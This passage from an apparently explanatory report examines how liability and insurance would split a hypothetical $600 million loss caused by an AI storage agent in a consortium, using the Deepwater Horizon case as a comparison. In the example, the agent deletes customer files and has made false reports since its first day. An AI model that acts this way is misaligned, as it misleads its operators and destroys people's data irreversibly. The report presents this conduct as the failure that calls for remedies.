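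Anadarko objected to a penalty for "events beyond its control", according to Carrier Management (2015). The government had rarely pursued owners like Anadarko before, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) called doing so almost unprecedented. MOEX settled with the authorities for $70 million in penalties and $20 million of conservation projects, according to EPA's *MOEX Offshore 2007 LLC Settlement* (2012).

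| Company | Role | Share of fault | Main payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Operator, owned 65% | 67% | More than $60 billion in total |
| Transocean | Supplied the rig and crew | 30% | $1.4 billion |
| Halliburton | Cemented and monitored the well | 3% | $1.1 billion |
| Anadarko | Owned 25% | Not negligent | $4.16 billion |
| MOEX | Owned 10% | Not part of the trial on fault | $1.16 billion |

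Anadarko had spent $38.5 million on drilling the Macondo well. Although it had made none of the mistakes, it paid more than a hundred times that amount for the spill, nearly three times what Transocean paid. BHP's close involvement in the Samarco dam helped make it liable. Anadarko still had to pay, although it avoided a finding of negligence because it was not closely involved in Macondo.

A passive partner in an AI consortium would face a similar risk only if the law or the contract made it share losses regardless of fault. A data partner that has to accept such a term should at least negotiate a cap. Anadarko and BP could each pay for their own mistakes and the other's, but not every consortium will have members that can.

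### A $600 million loss

Suppose the telephone company also sells storage to businesses, and the agent's deletions cost customers $600 million. This time a court finds all four makers careless, and assigns 10 percent of the fault to the university, 20 percent to the cloud company, 40 percent to the start-up and 30 percent to the telephone company. The university can pay only $20 million and the start-up only $50 million, while the other two can pay any amount. The table shows what each would end up paying, in millions of dollars.

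| Who answers | University | Cloud company | Start-up | Telephone company | Customers receive | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each for its own share | 20 | 120 | 50 | 180 | 370 | 230 |
| All jointly and severally | 20 | 212 | 50 | 318 | 600 | 0 |
| The start-up alone, as lead | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 550 |
| A joint company with $100 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 |

Under several liability, the university owes $60 million but falls $40 million short, and the start-up owes $240 million but falls $190 million short. The customers bear the combined $230 million loss. Under joint and several liability, the two solvent companies have to cover it. If they split it two to three, in proportion to their shares of the fault, the cloud company pays an extra $92 million and the telephone company an extra $138 million.

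Not every legal system splits a shortfall this way. Without such a rule, whichever company the customers sue may have to cover all of it. The telephone company would then bear $410 million if it were sued, or the cloud company $350 million. Partners can avoid this risk by agreeing in advance how to divide the share of a partner that can't pay.

Other contract terms would also change how much each company bears without changing how much the customers receive. If the telephone company had promised to indemnify the cloud company against all claims, the telephone company would bear $530 million. The customers would still receive $600 million, as long as one of the two companies could pay.

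Having a lead organisation works badly for customers in this example only because the lead is the start-up. If the cloud company were the lead, the customers would receive everything. If it had secured indemnities matching its partners' shares of the fault, the cloud company would recover $250 million from them and bear the other $350 million itself. The joint company's customers would receive more than $100 million if they could prove that one of its owners had itself done wrong, but that would take a second lawsuit. How much customers recover therefore depends at least as much on the wealth of the organisation held liable as on the liability rule.

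### Why insurance covers less than it used to

Insurance could cover part of the shortfall, but in 2026 many insurers were withdrawing from AI risks. In January, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest applies to general liability policies, the basic cover most businesses hold, and excludes bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms "arising out of generative artificial intelligence".

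*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article by the trade association Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America, quotes the definition of generative AI. It covers any model that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", including text and code. The storage agent fits this definition, although its customers might argue that the harm arose from what it deleted rather than anything it wrote. Some insurers leave less room for that argument. The legal blog Policyholder Pulse quotes a Hamilton Insurance Group clause that excludes claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI.

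By July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the standard exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were also spreading through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover faulty professional work. The errors-and-omissions exclusions matter more to the storage agent's makers, because most general liability policies would not have paid for lost files anyway. In the United States, those policies normally cover damage to tangible property, and the standard wording does not treat electronic data as tangible. The start-up would therefore depend on its errors-and-omissions policy.

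The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the new standard exclusion is optional and that other kinds of policy may still cover some AI losses. Rosanes (2026) reported in September, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, that many policies do not mention AI, which may leave claims in dispute. Some British insurers have begun to state expressly that they cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

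In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. She has a commercial interest, since her company aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks, but the other reports from 2026 mostly support her.

#### New policies and their limits

A few firms now sell insurance specifically for AI. In 2025 the American start-up AIUC began offering up to $50 million of cover for losses caused by AI agents. That much cover would be generous for an ordinary error, but it is a twelfth of the loss in the example.

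Who pays also depends on what triggers an insurance payment. In the same year, insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy with the company Armilla that pays if an AI system performs worse than an initial assessment led the parties to expect. This works well for a chatbot whose accuracy declines. The storage agent's performance never declined, because it had made false reports from its first day. The telephone company would have to argue that the agent performed worse than the assessment had led it to expect, while the insurer might reply that the agent had not changed.

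Insurers are understandably cautious. They normally rely on different customers having accidents at different times, but one fault in a widely used model may harm thousands of users at once. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes this problem and adds that insurers may struggle to decide whether such claims come from one event or many.

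That decision can change the payment considerably. Suppose a policy pays up to $50 million for each event, after the start-up pays the first $100,000, and 5,000 customers lose $120,000 each. If the deletions count as one event, the insurer pays $50 million. If each customer's loss is a separate event, it pays $20,000 for each, or $100 million in total, unless the policy also has a yearly limit.

### Minimum capital, guarantees and compulsory insurance

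Legislators or the partners themselves could make more money available by requiring the joint company to hold a minimum amount of capital. If it held $600 million instead of $100 million, it could pay every customer in the example. The money would be there even if all its owners went bankrupt, as long as the law stopped the company from spending it or paying it out as dividends. But the owners would have to tie up an extra $500 million against a loss that might never happen. Few universities or start-ups could contribute, so the requirement would favour consortia of large companies.

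A guarantee is cheaper, because the owners pay only if the company can't, but the amount customers receive depends heavily on how much each owner guarantees. If each of the four owners guaranteed a quarter of the missing $500 million, each would owe $125 million. The university could pay only $20 million and the start-up only $50 million, so the customers would receive $420 million. If the cloud company and the telephone company each guaranteed the entire shortfall, the customers would receive all $600 million. Those two companies would give up much of the protection of limited liability, but they would have a strong reason to check the joint company's safety work.

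Victims can't rely on a wealthy parent company to pay if it hasn't promised to. Barbier found the parent companies of BP's and Transocean's subsidiaries not liable under maritime law. *MOEX To Pay BP $1.1B Over Deepwater Horizon Spill* (Bricketto, 2011) reports that MOEX Offshore's parent agreed to pay BP. In a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BP's chief executive praised Mitsui for "standing behind its affiliate", which suggests that not everyone had taken the payment for granted. When BP's subsidiary later settled with the American authorities and agreed to pay over many years, its parent companies guaranteed the payments.

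Compulsory insurance, which Trout proposes for catastrophes, spreads the cost over time. If the law required the start-up, as lead, to carry $300 million of cover, the customers would receive $350 million instead of $50 million. But such a requirement works only if somebody will sell the insurance. In the 2026 market, requiring $600 million of cover could amount to a ban on consortia that insurers don't know well. The state could sell the missing cover itself, or developers could form a pool like the one American nuclear operators have.

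For most consortia, a mixture would work better than any one of these. The joint company could keep its $100 million of capital for small claims and the first payments after a large one, and buy the $50 million of insurance it can get. The cloud company and the telephone company could guarantee the next $450 million. Each company would know the most it could lose, and the university could take part without risking its existence. The partners would have to set the limits before release and raise them as the model gained users or permissions, because a limit that suits a trial with 1,000 customers would be far too low for a service with 10 million.

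### What money cannot repair

Courts can put a price on the family photographs that the storage agent deleted, but paying the customers won't bring the photographs back. The Macondo spill left much worse harm that payment couldn't undo. Eleven workers died, and their families could receive only money. Companies and governments spent about $14 billion on the response, but 393 miles of shoreline still had visible oil four years later.

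In a catastrophe with thousands of deaths, the money would probably run out. A company worth $50 billion can pay no more than that, whether the damage is $50 billion or $5 trillion, and guarantees from other companies only raise the limit. Several insurers could fail at the same time. Payments would also come late, assuming the courts and banks were still working normally. BHP's victims in Brazil were still waiting for damages from the English courts eleven years after the dam collapsed.

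For harm on that scale, the partners' money does more good if they spend it before the failure, on independent tests, a slower release and ways to reverse what a model does. If the telephone company had used some storage space to keep deleted files for 30 days where the agent couldn't reach them, any customer who noticed a missing file in that time would have got it back.
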